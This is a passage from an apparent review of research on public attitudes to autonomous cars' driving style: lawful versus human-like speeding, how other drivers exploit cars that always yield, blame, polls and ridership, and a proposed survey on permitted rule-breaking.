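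Lawful driving sometimes felt unsafe to participants. The car passed other vehicles on the right only where German law allows it. Participants who had not chosen the car's driving style rated the safety of these passes at 0.45, compared with 2.60 among those who had. Most participants did not know the rule, so a message on the car's screen might reassure them better than a change in its driving.

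Other studies mostly agree that people want a calmer car. Insurance Journal (2021) reported a survey of 352 people, most of whom wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted how an automated car drove in a simulator. They consistently made it drive more slowly and smoothly than they did, with larger gaps. The researchers had told them to obey traffic rules when driving manually, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have set the car to speed.

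Some evidence, however, suggests that people want an automated car to drive as they do. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, summarise earlier research as showing that people are more comfortable when a car imitates their driving. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 people preferred almost the same speed with partial automation (96 km/h) as without it (99 km/h), and those who liked to drive faster also wanted the automation to go faster. People who have to supervise a car may still think of themselves as its driver, and may want calmer driving only once they can stop watching the road.

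The speed settings that owners choose in cars already on sale would be stronger evidence, because those owners risk real delays and fines. Surveys about speed limiters are a rough substitute. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked American drivers about technology that warns them when they speed or holds the car to the limit. The share who would accept it in their own car ranged from nearly a quarter to more than half, depending on the version, and fell as the system took more control.

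That resistance may weaken when people stop driving. Members of the foundation's focus groups said they enjoyed controlling the car and showing skill, and some sped to relieve boredom. A passenger in a self-driving car isn't controlling it or showing skill, and can relieve boredom with a phone. Speeding still saves the passenger time, but overall the experiments give a company little reason to copy ordinary speeding for its customers' comfort.

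### Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians nearby

*To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026), which combines 24 articles with 5,778 participants, finds that people drive less cooperatively towards autonomous vehicles than towards human drivers, by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.31). This is a small effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical driver facing an autonomous vehicle is about as cooperative as someone at the 42nd percentile among drivers facing a human. More recent studies found more cooperation, perhaps because drivers are getting used to the cars, or because the cars and the experiments have improved.

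A car's driving style also affects how others treat it. *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) describes an online survey built partly around the game of chicken, in which two drivers want to go first and crash if neither gives way. If, for example, going first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −20, going first is the better choice only when the other car gives way more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time. A driver therefore does better by going first against a car known to give way every time.

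Respondents more often refused to cooperate with vehicles that drove conservatively, and this effect was stronger when the vehicle was automated. The finding supports Nathaniel Fairfield's complaint that people "stomp on" a car that always yields. But a car with right of way can lawfully go, so the finding is not an argument for breaking the law. Companies can reduce the problem by programming a car to take its turn promptly, but they cannot eliminate it, because any acceptable car will brake for someone who goes out of turn.

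Some drivers are more likely than others to take advantage of autonomous vehicles. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic*, a larger share of autonomous vehicles led aggressive and moderate drivers to change how they made lane-change decisions. At left turns, only aggressive drivers were affected. Defensive drivers did not change in either situation. The researchers warn that more autonomous vehicles could make some drivers more aggressive. A company that tests its cars only among defensive drivers would miss this effect.

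Marking a car as autonomous might invite people to exploit it, or help them understand it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing encounters with human-driven and automated vehicles. Only drivers with a moderate style cooperated less simply because the other vehicle was automated. In the small experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants judged vehicles by how they drove even without clear information about which were automated, and one called the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". Both results suggest that removing the label would not hide a distinctive driving style. A better test would be to drive the same car along the same streets with and without markings and count how often people cut in front of it.

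Pedestrians want autonomous vehicles to behave predictably even where there are no lanes. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian and Azad (2025) asked 116 people online about an autonomous golf cart moving through a crowd. The respondents expected the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups of pedestrians.

On real streets, people object to lawbreaking and obstruction as well as to excessive caution. The public comments in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* include a complaint about cars that signal one way and go another, or fail to yield to people on crossings. In *Honking at Waymos*, Plocek (2026) describes a driver who leaned on the horn when a Waymo blocked traffic to let its passengers out. A diner nearby shouted that there was no driver to hear it. Plocek sided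 with the honking driver, arguing that the car can detect a horn and that the company should learn when its cars annoy people. Human taxi drivers make this kind of stop too, though one anecdote cannot show how often people honk at Waymos for it.

### Blame

People also seem to forgive automated vehicles less readily than human drivers. In two studies of mistakes on the road, participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but they blamed automated vehicles more regardless (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*).

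*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports a similar gap in two experiments on dilemmas between sacrificing the person in the vehicle and sacrificing pedestrians. Participants judged the same actions as morally better when a human driver took them. The gap narrowed when the researchers gave the autonomous vehicle human characteristics. Blame therefore depends partly on how a company presents its vehicle, so the company might reduce blame without improving the driving.

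A planned breach of a traffic rule is different from a mistake or an impossible choice. People may judge a car programmed to drive at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone even more harshly, but be lenient about one programmed to cross a solid line to save a child. The experiments still suggest that a company should not count on the tolerance people show a neighbour who speeds a little.

### What polls and ridership measure

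Polls usually measure general comfort with driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73% of Britons were uneasy about them, the highest share of the eight countries. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that their greatest fear is job losses, which no change in driving style would address. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell in the United States over that period. The most common concern was malfunction, which would include a car missing a red light but not one designed to keep up with speeding traffic.

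Local opinion can also be about a particular company. FOX 4's *Poll* reports that 73% of respondents in Austin, where Tesla launched its robotaxi service, said the company should not operate it, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. The answers could reflect the cars' driving, Tesla's reputation or both.

Riders are much more positive. J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* found in 2024 that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population who had not. But people who are already confident are more likely to try one. Gallup found that the one in ten Americans who had ridden in a driverless car were largely men, people under 50, graduates, higher earners, or city and suburban residents. Vasile and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning the same people before and after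 their ride, and found that trust in automated systems rose only from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

Ridership has the same limitation. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025, according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). That shows many people will ride at the price charged, but not whether they approve of how the cars treat traffic rules, and it leaves out pedestrians. In Los Angeles County, only 5% of the 1,280 residents in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) had recently used such a service, so ridership there is little evidence of what most residents think.

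People's attitudes to autonomous cars may not predict how they behave in one. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) found no effect of attitudes on how often participants intervened or where they looked, and concluded that studies without field tests may be unreliable. But their own field test had only 12 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

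### Asking whether a car may break a rule

In an early reader poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?*, Robohub asked, "How strictly should an autonomous car driving in a city follow the speed limit?" A third of respondents answered that it should never exceed the limit. Readers of a robotics website are not a representative sample of the public, and the phrase "how strictly" suggests that some flexibility is normal. The question also gives no reason for speeding, although the reason can change people's answers, as the British consultation on mounting the pavement showed.

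People's opinions about human drivers are an unreliable guide to what they would accept from autonomous vehicles. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety classed 21% of American drivers as strict supporters of speed limits and 26% as believing that both rules and context matter. Someone in the second group might trust their own judgment of the context but not a machine's. Drivers were also more willing to accept speed-limiting technology in the cars of certain others, such as young drivers and proven offenders, than in their own.

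No survey described here asks a representative sample whether a driverless car may break particular rules for particular reasons. A good one would put specific situations to respondents, with wording such as this:

| Situation | Question |
|---|---|
| Speeding traffic | The limit is 30 mph and other cars are doing 36. Should the car stay at 30 or match them? |
| Blocked lane | A parked lorry blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is empty. May the car cross a solid line to pass? |
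| Emergency | A child runs out and the oncoming lane is empty. May the car cross a solid line to avoid the child? |
| Ambulance | The pavement is empty. May the car mount it at walking pace to let an ambulance through? |

The speeding question should also state how much time the car would save and that it would have 44% more energy in a crash. For every situation, half the respondents would read about a human driver instead of a driverless car, which would show whether people hold machines to a different standard for the same breach. The researchers would also randomly assign each person to answer as a passenger, a nearby cyclist or a resident of the street. They would then ask whether the company, a regulator or the legislature should decide.

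The survey would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups when opinion is evenly split. Comparing three roles would take about 4,700 respondents. The researchers should repeat the survey at least once, because answers collected the week after California banned Waymo from its freeways might differ from those collected a month earlier.
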